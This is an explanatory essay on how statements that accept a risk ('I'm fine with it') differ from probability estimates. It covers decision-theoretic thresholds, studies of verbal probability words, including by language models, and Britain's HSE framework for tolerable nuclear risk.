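# Statements that accept a risk: attitudes, not probability estimates

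## What a person says when they accept a risk

Someone asked whether a plan is too risky might reply "There is a 5% chance it fails" or "I'm fine with it." The first reply is a probability estimate, a judgement of how likely an event is, and anyone who keeps a record can check it against what happens. The second is a risk-acceptance statement, a statement that the speaker is willing to go ahead despite a possible harm. Regulators, patients, investors, engineers and the users of AI agents all make such statements, often in much the same words ("some risk is okay", "we can live with that"), and they seldom add how likely they think the harm is. Without that estimate, listeners often take the speaker to mean that the harm is improbable.

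A small office is about to update the software that holds its customer records. The technician says there is a 5% chance the update fails. The manager could spend an hour making a backup first, but she says she is fine with going ahead without one.

A single failure would not prove the technician wrong, since someone who gives a 5% chance of failure expects occasional failures. But if she gives 200 updates that same 5% chance, about ten should fail, and if sixty do, her estimates are bad. Forecasters measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 5% forecast scores 0.0025 when the update works and 0.9025 when it fails. If one update in twenty fails, a technician who always says 5% will average 0.0475, and a colleague who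 always says 30% will average 0.11.

No such record could show that the manager was wrong. If the update fails and the records are lost, she may be sorry and her superiors may think she was foolish, but she was still willing to take the risk. Evidence against her statement would have to be about her, such as evidence that she quietly made the backup anyway or would have backed out if someone had asked her a second time.

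Part of the confusion comes from the word "risk". Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* lists five common technical meanings, including an unwanted event that may or may not occur (lung cancer is a risk of smoking), the probability of that event, and its statistical expectation value, which is roughly the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. In everyday speech, "risk" tends to mean the event. Paragraph 12 of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives an example from horse racing. When we see a steeplechaser go for a high fence, we may say "that's risky", meaning less that the horse will probably hit the fence than that the result will be nasty if it does. An onlooker can therefore call the fence risky while thinking a fall unlikely, and a rider who expects to land on soft ground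 can be fine with the fence even if she thinks a fall quite likely.

The UK Health and Safety Executive held that any estimate of a risk has to specify the event, its probability and its severity, meaning how bad the harm is if it happens. A person's decision to accept the risk also depends on whether the harm is reversible, the benefit of going ahead and the person's risk attitude. Reversibility is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo the harm. Risk attitude is how much risk the person is willing to take for a given benefit, whatever they think the probability is.

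The benefit is the easiest of these to forget. In *Acceptable Risk*, Baruch Fischhoff (1994) pointed out that people choose courses of action, some of whose consequences are risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver accepts some danger in order to arrive, and may accept more by overtaking a slow car, or less by delaying the journey home until well after the bars have closed. Fischhoff thought that people lose this context so easily in ordinary talk that they might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk". He also cited a survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency that looked for such a level across government programmes and found none that held in all cases.

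### The threshold B/L

The simplest model of acceptance needs only three quantities. Let B be the value of the benefit, L the loss if the harm happens, and p the probability that the speaker believes the harm to have. The expected loss is pL. A person who simply compares expected loss with benefit goes ahead when pL is at most B, or, dividing both sides by L, when

p ≤ B/L.

The ratio B/L is the threshold probability, the highest probability of that harm at which the person would still go ahead for that benefit.

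Suppose the manager values the saved hour at £50. If a failed update would cost the office £500 in retyping, her threshold is 50/500, or 10%. If it would wipe out records worth £50,000, her threshold is 50/50,000, or 0.1%. She may sincerely say "some risk is okay" in both cases, though the highest probabilities she will accept differ by a factor of a hundred. The technician's 5% falls between them. At 5%, the expected loss is £25 in the first case, which is less than the hour is worth to her, and £2,500 in the second, which is far more.

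The formula assumes that she keeps the benefit even if the harm occurs. If a failure would also make her lose the hour she had saved, she gains B only with probability 1 − p, and the threshold becomes B/(B + L). A 10% threshold then falls to 9.1%, and a 0.1% threshold hardly changes, so the simpler ratio is good enough for most purposes. A harm that she can easily undo has a smaller L, and so a higher threshold.

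Weather forecasters have long applied the same comparison to people deciding whether to take precautions. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a user who stands to lose L in bad weather and can prevent the loss by spending C beforehand. The user should spend the money when the forecast probability exceeds C/L, so if the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth taking on any forecast above 10%. A user who skips the precaution accepts the risk and saves C. On a forecast of 5%, this user does nothing, while a neighbour whose precaution costs a hundredth of the loss takes it, though both believe the same forecast. The forecaster does not need to know anyone's ratio, and the estimates can be graded without settling how much risk anyone ought to take. Palmer and Richardson recount that the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1966 that the economic value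 of a set of forecasts, averaged over every ratio between 0 and 1, equals a standard score built on the Brier score.

A version of the comparison also appears in American negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Learned Hand (1947) had to decide who should pay for the barge Anna C, which broke from her moorings in New York in January 1944 and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If someone aboard had noticed the leak, nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. Hand wrote P for the probability that a barge breaks away, L for the resulting injury and B for the burden of adequate precautions, and made the owner's liability depend on whether B is less than PL. B corresponds to the benefit above, because a careless owner avoids that burden. Hand did not consider how comfortable the attendant had been about leaving. He assigned no numbers to the variables,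 and ruled only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, barring an excuse.

### What the listener still does not know

A listener in the office who hears only "some risk is okay" learns that the manager's p is no greater than her B/L, provided she means it and reasons roughly as the model describes. The listener does not learn either value. A manager who thinks failure is 8% likely and stands to lose £500 will go ahead, and so will one who thinks it is 0.05% likely and stands to lose £50,000. So will a third who thinks it is 40% likely and stands to lose £100, since her threshold is 50%.

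The inequality does not include the true probability of failure. A manager may believe the probability is 0.05%, accept a possible loss of £50,000 on that basis, and be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Her statement is still sincere, even though she is accepting an expected loss of £2,500 for an hour worth £50.

Economists face this difficulty whenever they try to infer people's reasons from their choices. Charles Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrated it with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that they care about fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two sets of values (one purely selfish, one that weighs both players' payoffs equally) with three sets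 of beliefs about which offers responders would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. Two of those four are selfish and offer half because they expect responders to reject less, so an observer cannot tell from the offer alone whether a proposer is generous or expects a lower offer to be rejected.

A researcher who is wrong about what people believe can also be wrong about what they value. Manski found that in studies of why young people go to college, a researcher who wrongly assumes that students consider their own ability when they estimate future earnings may conclude that they do not care about earnings. He proposed asking people for their probabilities instead of guessing them. Since the early 1990s, survey economists have increasingly asked respondents for the percentage chance of events such as losing a job or becoming the victim of a crime.

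### Acceptance as evidence of belief

Still, a person's willingness to accept a risk seems to be some evidence of how likely they think it is. Few people would knowingly take a one-in-three chance of death to save an hour, so someone who cheerfully accepts a deadly risk for a small convenience presumably thinks death is unlikely.

If a listener knows how much a person values the benefit of taking a risk and how much they would lose if the harm occurred, the person's acceptance puts an upper limit on the probability they assign to the harm. Suppose someone would give up £2 million to avoid a harm that was certain to happen, but runs the risk of it for an hour's activity worth £50 to them. If they are weighing the benefit against the expected loss, they must put the probability at no more than 1 in 40,000. They may believe it is 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 50 million, or they may never have considered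 the possibility. The limit is this low only because the benefit is so small. HSE remarked that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that the average chance of her dying as a result is of the order of 1 in 10,000. Many women would presumably go ahead even if the risk were several times higher, so a listener can infer little from their decision about what they believe the risk to be.

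A listener who could vary the terms could estimate the manager's probability of loss, p, more precisely. If she skips the backup to save £50 but would not skip it to save £40, with £500 at stake both times, her p is between 8% and 10%. Enough offers like these could narrow the range closely. Economists in effect use this method to infer beliefs from bets, and it requires knowing what the stakes are worth to the person who bets.

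That knowledge is harder to get than it looks. Elias Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness and may recover within the year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she sees a 10% chance that he will stay paralysed. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, because they can spend it together, the implied probability is about 18%. If it is worth half as much when he is well, the figure is about 5%. Her behaviour is consistent with any probability between 0% and 100%, depending on how much a dollar is worth to her in each case.

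Decision theorists have long known about this difficulty, which they call the identification problem. Leonard Savage, whose theory derives personal probabilities from choices, conceded in a letter to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it", at least until something better turned up. This is a clear risk-acceptance statement because he acknowledged how serious the problem was. Tsakas proposes having the woman bet on something connected with her husband's recovery that she doesn't otherwise care about, such as whether he received the real drug or the placebo in a trial, and inferring her belief from those bets. This method requires a carefully designed set of bets, which a passing remark doesn't provide.

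Inferring belief from acceptance also assumes that people prefer less risk, other things being equal, and some do not. Elke Weber's *Who's Afraid of a Little Risk?* (1999) describes an experiment in which commuters chose between pairs of trains with uncertain arrival times and later judged which train in each pair was riskier. In some pairs both trains were faster than the usual hour, and in others both were slower. When the experimenters inferred each commuter's attitude to risk from the shape of a utility curve, only 22% had the same attitude to gains and losses of time. When they looked instead at whether commuters chose the train they themselves judged riskier, 87% were consistent. So much of what looks like a change in people's willingness to take risks may be a change in how risky they think the options are, which supports inferring belief from acceptance. Yet about a third of the consistent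 commuters preferred the train they judged riskier, although the average arrival times in each pair were about the same. It would have been wrong to infer that these commuters thought the train they accepted was the safer one.

### Belief, value and attitude in decision theory

Using the ratio B/L also assumes that every pound has the same value to the speaker, who neither likes nor dislikes risk. In finance, risk attitude is the number of units of risk that a person will tolerate for one unit of return (Weber, 2003, *Origins and Functions of Perceptions of Risk*). Economists who work with expected utility usually describe risk attitude by the shape of the utility function u, which relates money to its value for the person. If u flattens as wealth grows, losing a sum lowers the person's utility more than gaining the same sum would raise it, so the person turns down fair gambles.

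In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964), John Pratt measured this caution and related it to the premium a person would pay to be rid of a risk. His measure, also named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is −u″(x)/u′(x), the rate at which the curve bends at wealth x relative to its slope there. For small gambles with no expected gain or loss, the premium is roughly half the variance multiplied by this number.

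The effect on the manager's threshold depends on how much she could lose. Suppose the money is her own, she has £60,000, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook choice. For the £500 loss, her threshold falls only from 10% to 9.96%, because the utility curve is nearly straight over such a small change in wealth. For the £50,000 loss, it falls by more than half, from 0.1% to about 0.047%.

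People still disagree about whether the bend in the curve shows only that each extra pound is worth less to her, or that she dislikes gambling. Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue in *What's in a u?* that it reflects both, and that two people who value money identically can still accept different gambles because one of them minds uncertainty more.

Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, treats risk attitude as separate from probability and utility. Her example is a man choosing between a dull, stable job, worth 4 units of utility to him, and a start-up that may turn out to be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 29% and 1%. The ordinary weighted average for the start-up is 4.01, so by the orthodox rule he should slightly prefer it. Buchak instead starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible gains above it. He is sure of at least 1, and has an 80% chance of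 at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least a further 2, and a 1% chance of 1 more. She then applies a risk function r to each of those probabilities before using it as a weight. With the same probabilities and utilities, r(p) = p², which shrinks the weight of anything short of certain, makes the start-up worth 3.10, so he takes the stable job, while r(p) = √p makes it worth 4.88, so he takes the start-up.

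We can apply her formula to the skipped backup by counting each pound as one unit of utility. With £500 at stake, the manager's threshold is 10% if she leaves probabilities unchanged, about 5% if she is cautious and squares them, and 19% if she is bold and takes their square roots. The technician's estimate of 5% is just under the most a cautious manager would accept, and a bold one would accept almost four times that risk.

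Buchak proves that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, they determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and utilities up to a choice of scale. The theorem requires preferences over a range of gambles, but a single "I'm fine with it" expresses only one preference.

### Other reasons for saying it

So far the manager has weighed something before she speaks, but people also say they are fine with a risk without weighing anything, because the phrase has other uses.

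When a manager tells a technician that she accepts the risk of skipping a backup, she is often giving permission. The technician may go ahead, and the manager will share the blame if the records are lost. The manager may have no view of the odds and be trusting the technician to have one. The technician, meanwhile, may take the permission as a sign that the manager has looked into the danger and found it small. Each is then relying on a judgement that the other never made. Permission also has a scope of acceptance, meaning the particular harms, actions and period that the statement covers, and speakers rarely spell it out. A manager who lets the technician skip one backup has not agreed to skip later ones, though the technician could easily think so.

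A speaker may also call a risk acceptable to end a conversation or to be polite. When a colleague raises the same worry for the fourth time at ten to six, "it's fine, some risk is okay" may mean that everyone should go home. A visitor who is nervous of dogs may say that she is fine with the host's Alsatian because otherwise he would have to shut it in the kitchen. She may think a bite is much more likely than she would normally accept, in which case even the ceiling B/L is no guide to her belief. The ceiling can still apply if B includes the benefit of avoiding awkwardness, but then the listener has to guess the new value of B.

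## Words that do report probability: "unlikely", "possible" and "rarely"

The technician in the small office gave the manager a number, but many people would have said something like "it's unlikely to fail". That is vaguer than 5%, but it is still a probability estimate, and it would be wrong if most such updates failed. For more than half a century, researchers have asked people what percentage they take such words to mean. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) recount in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that Sherman Kent of the Central Intelligence Agency began the systematic study of these words, which are common in intelligence reports.

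Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected the averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers, and for most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies. The averages for the extreme words were close to 0% or 100% but did not reach them, with "always" at 98%, "certain" at 95%, and "impossible" and "never" at 1%. The science writers' answers came from Mosteller and Youtz's own survey, archived as *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (2006). Of 637 members of the National Association of Science Writers, 238 replied. They gave a percentage for each expression, as well as the highest and lowest figures they thought their readers would choose.

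Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" or a negation such as "un-" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points short of 100, then "very likely" is 15 points short, at 85%, and "unlikely" is 15 points above zero. So "likely" and "unlikely" do not add up to 100. A technician who says the update is likely to work implies a 30% chance of failure, and one who says it is unlikely to fail implies 15%, though the two sentences sound like the same forecast.

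The word "possible" was an exception because people interpreted it in distinctly different ways. Some put it near zero, apparently taking it to mean only that the event could not be ruled out, and others put it near 50%. The human average is about 37%, which isn't typical of either group.

People also disagree a lot about what the other words mean, and averages hide this. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies in which laypeople gave numbers for probability words, used mostly to describe diseases and side effects.

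| Word | Pooled average | Lowest and highest study averages | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 10% | 7% to 21% | 0% to 80% |
| unlikely | 18% | 13% to 27% | 0% to 85% |
| possible | 43% | 37% to 62% | not given |
| common | 59% | 34% to 71% | 10% to 100% |
| probable | 70% | 66% to 74% | 20% to 100% |
| very likely | 84% | 75% to 93% | 20% to 100% |

The last column shows the most extreme answers in each study, so it makes the words look less useful than they are. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey of 123 people, the middle half of the answers ranged from 65% to 75% for "likely" and from 5% to 10% for "highly unlikely".

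Officials can define a word more tightly than that, but patients may still understand it differently. The European Commission's guidelines for drug labels reserve "rare" for side effects with a probability between 0.01% and 0.1%. Laypeople take the word to mean about 10%, which is at least a hundred times too high. A patient might refuse a drug when told that a side effect is "rare", but accept it when given the number. This misunderstanding is serious, but researchers could detect and measure it because "rare" is supposed to stand for a number.

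### Language models reading the same words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models about 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages. The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the basic task, the researchers asked each model for a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that an event described by the word would happen. The prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant, and they sent it ten times for each word.

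The models put the words in the same order as people, and matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and about 37 for people. The models also disagreed most with one another on that word. Tang and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of 17 expressions, so a model can order the words as people do and still give many of them different probabilities.

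Apart from the three fixed points, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's. The shift looked about two points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but Petridis and colleagues consider this difference only suggestive. Asking a model to explain its number usually made its answers more consistent but didn't remove the upward shift. In a few cases, it made the answers worse. For example, when asked about "almost certain", one small model estimated the probability that anyone would type the prompt and answered 1%.

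The upward shift could matter when a chatbot tells a patient that side effects are "unlikely". If the model uses the word for a higher probability than she does, she will underestimate the risk. This assumes that models choose words the same way they read them. Petridis and colleagues tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a word to describe it, and then asking in a separate query what number that word represented. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. Four of the smaller models had average errors above 25, the error they would get by always answering 50.

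Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used human ratings of 115 expressions to turn the hedges in GPT-4o's and DeepSeek-V3.1's own answers into numbers, then checked whether the less confident answers were more often wrong. The method did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics problems. A reader who reads a model's "probably" as if a person had written it will therefore often learn something about whether the answer is right, but can't count on it.

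Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) described a further weakness of older models in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Neither the people nor the models could know whether Maria's boss had two pets, so their own opinions should not have affected their answers. On these sentences, seven of the ten models agreed with the human population better than the average individual did.

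The next experiment used easy trivia, where the reader would usually know whether the speaker was right. The six best models gave answers averaging 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speakers had used the same words. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. The models were partly reporting their own view of the statement instead of the speaker's.

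### How the size of the harm affects the number

People do something similar when a probability word describes a harm. In 1996 Fischer and Jungermann asked whether "rarely" means the same thing for headaches as for blindness, as it should if it reports only a probability.

Weber and Hilton had already given reason to doubt this in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes one of their experiments, in which people imagined a doctor telling them about conditions such as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. The doctor used the same phrases for each condition, such as "slight chance", and participants estimated the numerical probability the doctor had in mind. Their estimates depended on how severe and how common they thought the condition was. Context also had strong effects that these two factors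 did not explain.

An event's base rate is how common it is in general, and it gives a listener a good reason to interpret the same word differently. "Possible" frost suggests a higher probability in January than in May. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, students read pairs of forecasts that differed only in the event's base rate. They gave clearly higher numbers to words such as "possible" and "usually" when the event was common. Professional weather forecasters showed the same pattern with medical examples, even though they use such words at work.

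Base rates can also affect how people turn numbers into words. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes another experiment, in which people learned the numerical probability of catching malaria on a trip. Those going to Honolulu chose phrases such as "quite unlikely", while those going to Calcutta chose stronger phrases and later remembered a higher probability.

Serious side effects are usually less common than mild ones, so on this account a listener should give "rare" a lower number when the side effect is serious. Andreadis and colleagues found some evidence of this in the pooled health studies, where "rare" averaged 14% for mild events and 10% for severe ones, and "common" averaged 50% for mild events and 43% for severe ones. Only three studies contributed to each figure, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

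The probability people attach to a word can vary widely with context, as avalanche warnings show. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 112 members of the public in Scotland took "likely" to mean about 50% on average, and 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 48%. The average in the health studies was 72%. Base rates may explain some of that gap, but the studies also asked the question differently.

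Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, studied an effect in the opposite direction. When a speaker says that a medical condition is "possible", listeners tend to assign it a higher probability the more severe it is. Bonnefon and Villejoubert attributed this to politeness. A doctor who is nearly sure that a patient has a grave illness may say "possible" to soften the news, and a patient who suspects this will raise their estimate. A minor illness needs little softening, so the patient takes the word as expressing real doubt. If this explanation is right, the bias should disappear among listeners who do not suspect tact.

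According to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert's listeners more often assumed that a speaker was being tactful when the news was severe. In other studies, listeners who thought a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted the probability they assigned to the word. However, almost all of this research had studied listeners, which leaves open how often speakers soften bad news this way. Andreadis and colleagues cite one study in which polite speakers generally conveyed lower risks than less polite ones, so the patient's suspicion has some support.

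Politeness may also help explain why the pooled health studies do not show the upward bias. Many of them covered the side effects of medicines, and a manufacturer writing a leaflet for thousands of strangers has less reason to be tactful than a doctor facing one patient.

Harris and Corner, who studied warnings of environmental harm, argued in 2011 that listeners also allow for the consequences of being wrong. Someone who underestimates a severe threat may fail to prepare for it, while someone who overestimates it only wastes some effort. Suppose a listener thinks that a speaker who says "unlikely" could mean anything from 10% to 30%, with every value equally plausible. If errors in both directions are equally bad, and twice as large an error is twice as bad, the best single guess is 20%. If an underestimate is three times as bad as an overestimate of the same size, the best guess is 25%,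 the figure with three-quarters of the range below it. The guess is 5 points higher because underestimating is worse, even though the listener's beliefs about what the speaker meant are the same.

These explanations can all be true at once. A patient may know that blindness is a less common side effect than headache, suspect that the doctor is softening bad news, and want to be on the safe side. The first lowers her estimate of the probability and the other two raise it, so severity could raise or lower the average estimate, depending on the speaker and the subject.

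### Why "fine" has no place on the scale

In the pooled health studies, specifying that a "rare" event was severe rather than mild changed the average by about four points. Severity can change the probability behind "some risk is okay" far more, as it did when the manager's threshold B/L fell by a factor of a hundred. Someone who hears only that an event is "unlikely" can reasonably start from a guess of 18%, but hearing only that a colleague is "fine with it" provides no comparable figure.

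Adding "very" to "unlikely" roughly halves the probability it suggests, whereas adding "perfectly" to "fine" may mean that the speaker would tolerate more risk, or just that she wants to end the conversation. People can also rank probability words against one another. In an online quiz created by Adam Kucharski, which Thimons (2026) describes in *Tidy Tuesday*, more than 5,000 people rated such phrases from 0 to 100 and compared them in pairs. They could sensibly decide whether "likely" means a higher probability than "realistic possibility", but they could not have compared "likely" with "fine with me" in this way.

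Mosteller and Youtz's 52 expressions and the 11 that Petridis and colleagues used are all words for probability or frequency, so neither study gives a number for "fine" or "acceptable". To get one, a researcher would first have to name a harm and a benefit. The researcher could then ask speakers for the highest probability at which they would still say "I'm fine with it", or ask listeners what probability they think the speaker has in mind. The manager might answer 10% for the skipped backup when the loss is £500, while a listener guesses that she thinks the chance of failure is 1%. Both answers could be right, because the manager may be willing to accept a much higher probability than the one she expects.

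## How Britain defined a "tolerable" risk from nuclear power stations

In the late 1980s, British safety officials attached probabilities to "tolerable", a word that, like "fine", expresses an attitude. They did so after Sir Frank Layfield reported in 1986 on the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station proposed for the Suffolk coast. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on the "tolerable" levels of risk to workers and the public. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public did not yet have enough information to understand how nuclear safety was regulated. HSE published its paper in February 1988 and invited comments. A second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point in Somerset, then examined the paper closely, and HSE revised it in 1992.

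HSE recalled that the word "tolerable" was new in this setting. Experts had mostly discussed industrial risks among themselves, and some said openly that ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk. HSE wrote for the general public instead, and held that experts alone should not make the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable, because that judgement also belongs to the people who bear the risk.

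Paragraph 10 distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", which many people use interchangeably. Tolerability is "a willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", with confidence that someone is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk do not regard it as negligible. They expect to keep it under review and reduce it further if they can. People who find a risk acceptable are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is".

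A tenant might tolerate an old gas boiler in this sense. She wants hot water, the landlord has the boiler serviced every year, and she expects him to replace it eventually. If he cancels the servicing, she can reasonably stop tolerating the boiler before anyone knows whether it has become more dangerous.

Neither definition includes a probability. The definition of "tolerable" includes conditions that people usually leave unsaid when they say "I'm fine with it". Because a person could meet all of those conditions at a risk of 1 in 500 or 1 in 500,000, HSE had to get its numbers from somewhere else.

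### The three regions and the duty to reduce risk

HSE divided risks into three regions. The top region contains risks too great to justify in ordinary circumstances, which an employer must reduce even if the expense puts the firm out of business. The bottom region, called "broadly acceptable", contains risks so small that the regulator need not ask for further improvement, provided that the employer keeps them that low. In the middle region, an employer may carry on only if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

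The courts had already interpreted "reasonably practicable" in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when an unsupported section of an underground road gave way, and the Court of Appeal had to decide whether the Board should have shored it up. Lord Justice Asquith held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may omit the precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Board lost because it had not shown this. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 placed a duty in the same terms on employers generally.

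Suppose a chemical works exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death every year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. Each neighbour's yearly risk would fall by 1 in 100,000, so the valve would prevent an expected 1,000 × 20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 deaths. HSE thought it reasonable to value a life at a minimum of £660,000, the figure the Department of Transport then used to appraise road schemes. At that figure, the valve is worth 0.2 × £660,000, or £132,000.

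Under Learned Hand's rule for the barge owner, the works would be negligent only if the valve cost less than £132,000. Under the stricter British duty, the works should still fit the valve at £200,000, because that is about one and a half times what it is worth, which is hardly a gross disproportion. The works can leave it out if it costs £5 million, or 38 times its worth.

The duty ends somewhere between those prices, but nobody knows exactly where. HSE described gross disproportion as a multiplier on the value of the safety benefit. With a multiplier of 3, the works would have to pay up to £396,000, and with 10, up to £1.32 million. The courts had never set a value for the multiplier, and neither regulators nor employers had asked for one, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers. The multiplier grows with the level of risk, so an employer just below the upper limit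 has to spend a lot even for a small reduction in risk, while one near the bottom of the middle region may not have to spend anything.

Real cases are rarely this simple. Regulators depend partly on the industry for cost estimates, and the industry may exaggerate. The same piece of equipment often makes a plant both safer and more reliable, so it is unclear how much of its price to count as the cost of safety. Nuclear inspectors also tend to raise problems for a designer to solve instead of demanding a particular device, which leaves no single item to price. For these reasons HSE had found only limited use for such calculations in assessing nuclear designs, and engineers and inspectors made most decisions by judgement.

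### Where the numbers came from

HSE expressed the limits as an individual's risk of death in a year.

| Yearly risk of death | What the figure marks | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear for much of their working lives | The riskier jobs in mining, offshore oil and construction |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | The average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
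| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for members of the public near a new nuclear power station | What the designers of a new station could achieve |
| 1 in 1 million | A broadly acceptable risk | The risk of being electrocuted at home |

HSE based the workers' limit on the risks of existing jobs. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted in any British industry, and HSE considered it reasonable to set the limit there. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. A 20-year-old British man had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying from any cause within a year, so a job at the limit would roughly double his risk.

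HSE then set the public's limit ten times lower, because people demand much more protection from risks that others impose on them than from risks they choose. It did not explain why it chose a factor of ten. HSE noted that the result "as it happens" matched the average risk of dying on the roads, so it used the traffic comparison to check the figure, not to derive it.

For the broadly acceptable level, HSE looked for a risk that people know about and largely ignore. A yearly risk of 1 in a million adds very little to the ordinary dangers of life. HSE judged that it does not worry people or change how they behave, provided they get some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. HSE called the risk of death by lightning, which is ten times smaller, "negligible", but did not use that word for a risk of 1 in a million.

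HSE used the same method for large accidents. A study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, had led to improvements that cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE inferred from these two cases that 1 in 1,000 a year might be the highest risk of a major disaster that the country would tolerate when it had little choice. It added that people might reasonably demand a lower risk from nuclear power, because they could choose to do without it.

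The figures came from death statistics and engineering studies, and could not have been derived from the meaning of "tolerable" alone. If mines and oil rigs had been five times safer, the same reasoning would have given limits of 1 in 5,000 for workers and 1 in 50,000 for the public, with no change to paragraph 10.

The method also assumes that people who run a risk have accepted it. A miner may never have seen the figure of 1 in 1,000, or may have taken the job because the pit was the only employer nearby. Manski's warning about inferring beliefs and values from choices applies here too. Psychologists had already begun to ask people how much risk they would accept, but HSE did not base its limits on such surveys.

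### One station or every plant?

Michael Barnes, the barrister who held the Hinkley Point inquiry, disagreed with HSE about the limit of acceptability for the risk to individual members of the public. He proposed 1 in 100,000, while HSE's limit was ten times higher.

In paragraph 173, HSE replied that Barnes had in effect said what would make this one proposal acceptable to him, and that this did not make 1 in 100,000 the highest tolerable risk from every industrial plant in the country. HSE therefore kept 1 in 10,000 as the general limit and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, since designers could broadly achieve it and inspectors could measure it. The benchmark was not absolute. HSE thought most people living near such a station would face a risk of about 1 in a million, but a handful might face a risk slightly above 1 in 100,000.

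The argument was about the scope of acceptance, and on this point HSE's reply seems right. A buyer who will take a particular house only if its roof is less than ten years old has not said that older roofs are unfit to live under. Similarly, Barnes was considering one station with its own benefits and alternatives, and the threshold B/L changes when the benefit does.

But the same reasoning causes trouble for HSE's own limit. Paragraph 10 ties tolerance to a benefit, yet the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to any large industrial plant, whatever it produces. HSE expected ALARP to bring most risks well below the limit, but that test compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, without considering the value of the plant's product. HSE held that a safety regulator should not decide whether a power station's benefits outweigh its costs, and left that decision to Parliament and the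 public.

Barnes also suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE regarded this as a useful check for managers but rejected it as a standard of tolerability, because the average depends on who is counted. A firm could lower the average by including office staff who never go near the reactor.

### How a stopping point became a target

In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the framework to every industry. The economist John Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, describes this as a development of the earlier ideas. The 2001 paper is now the main guide to how HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) apply safety law. ONR took over the regulation of nuclear sites after separating from HSE. The paper called the top region "unacceptable" and ranked activities by the concern they cause in society as well as by the risk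 to individuals. It kept 1 in a million as the broadly acceptable risk for a member of the public. Employers must still by law reduce risks in the broadly acceptable region where this is reasonably practicable, although regulators will not press them to do so.

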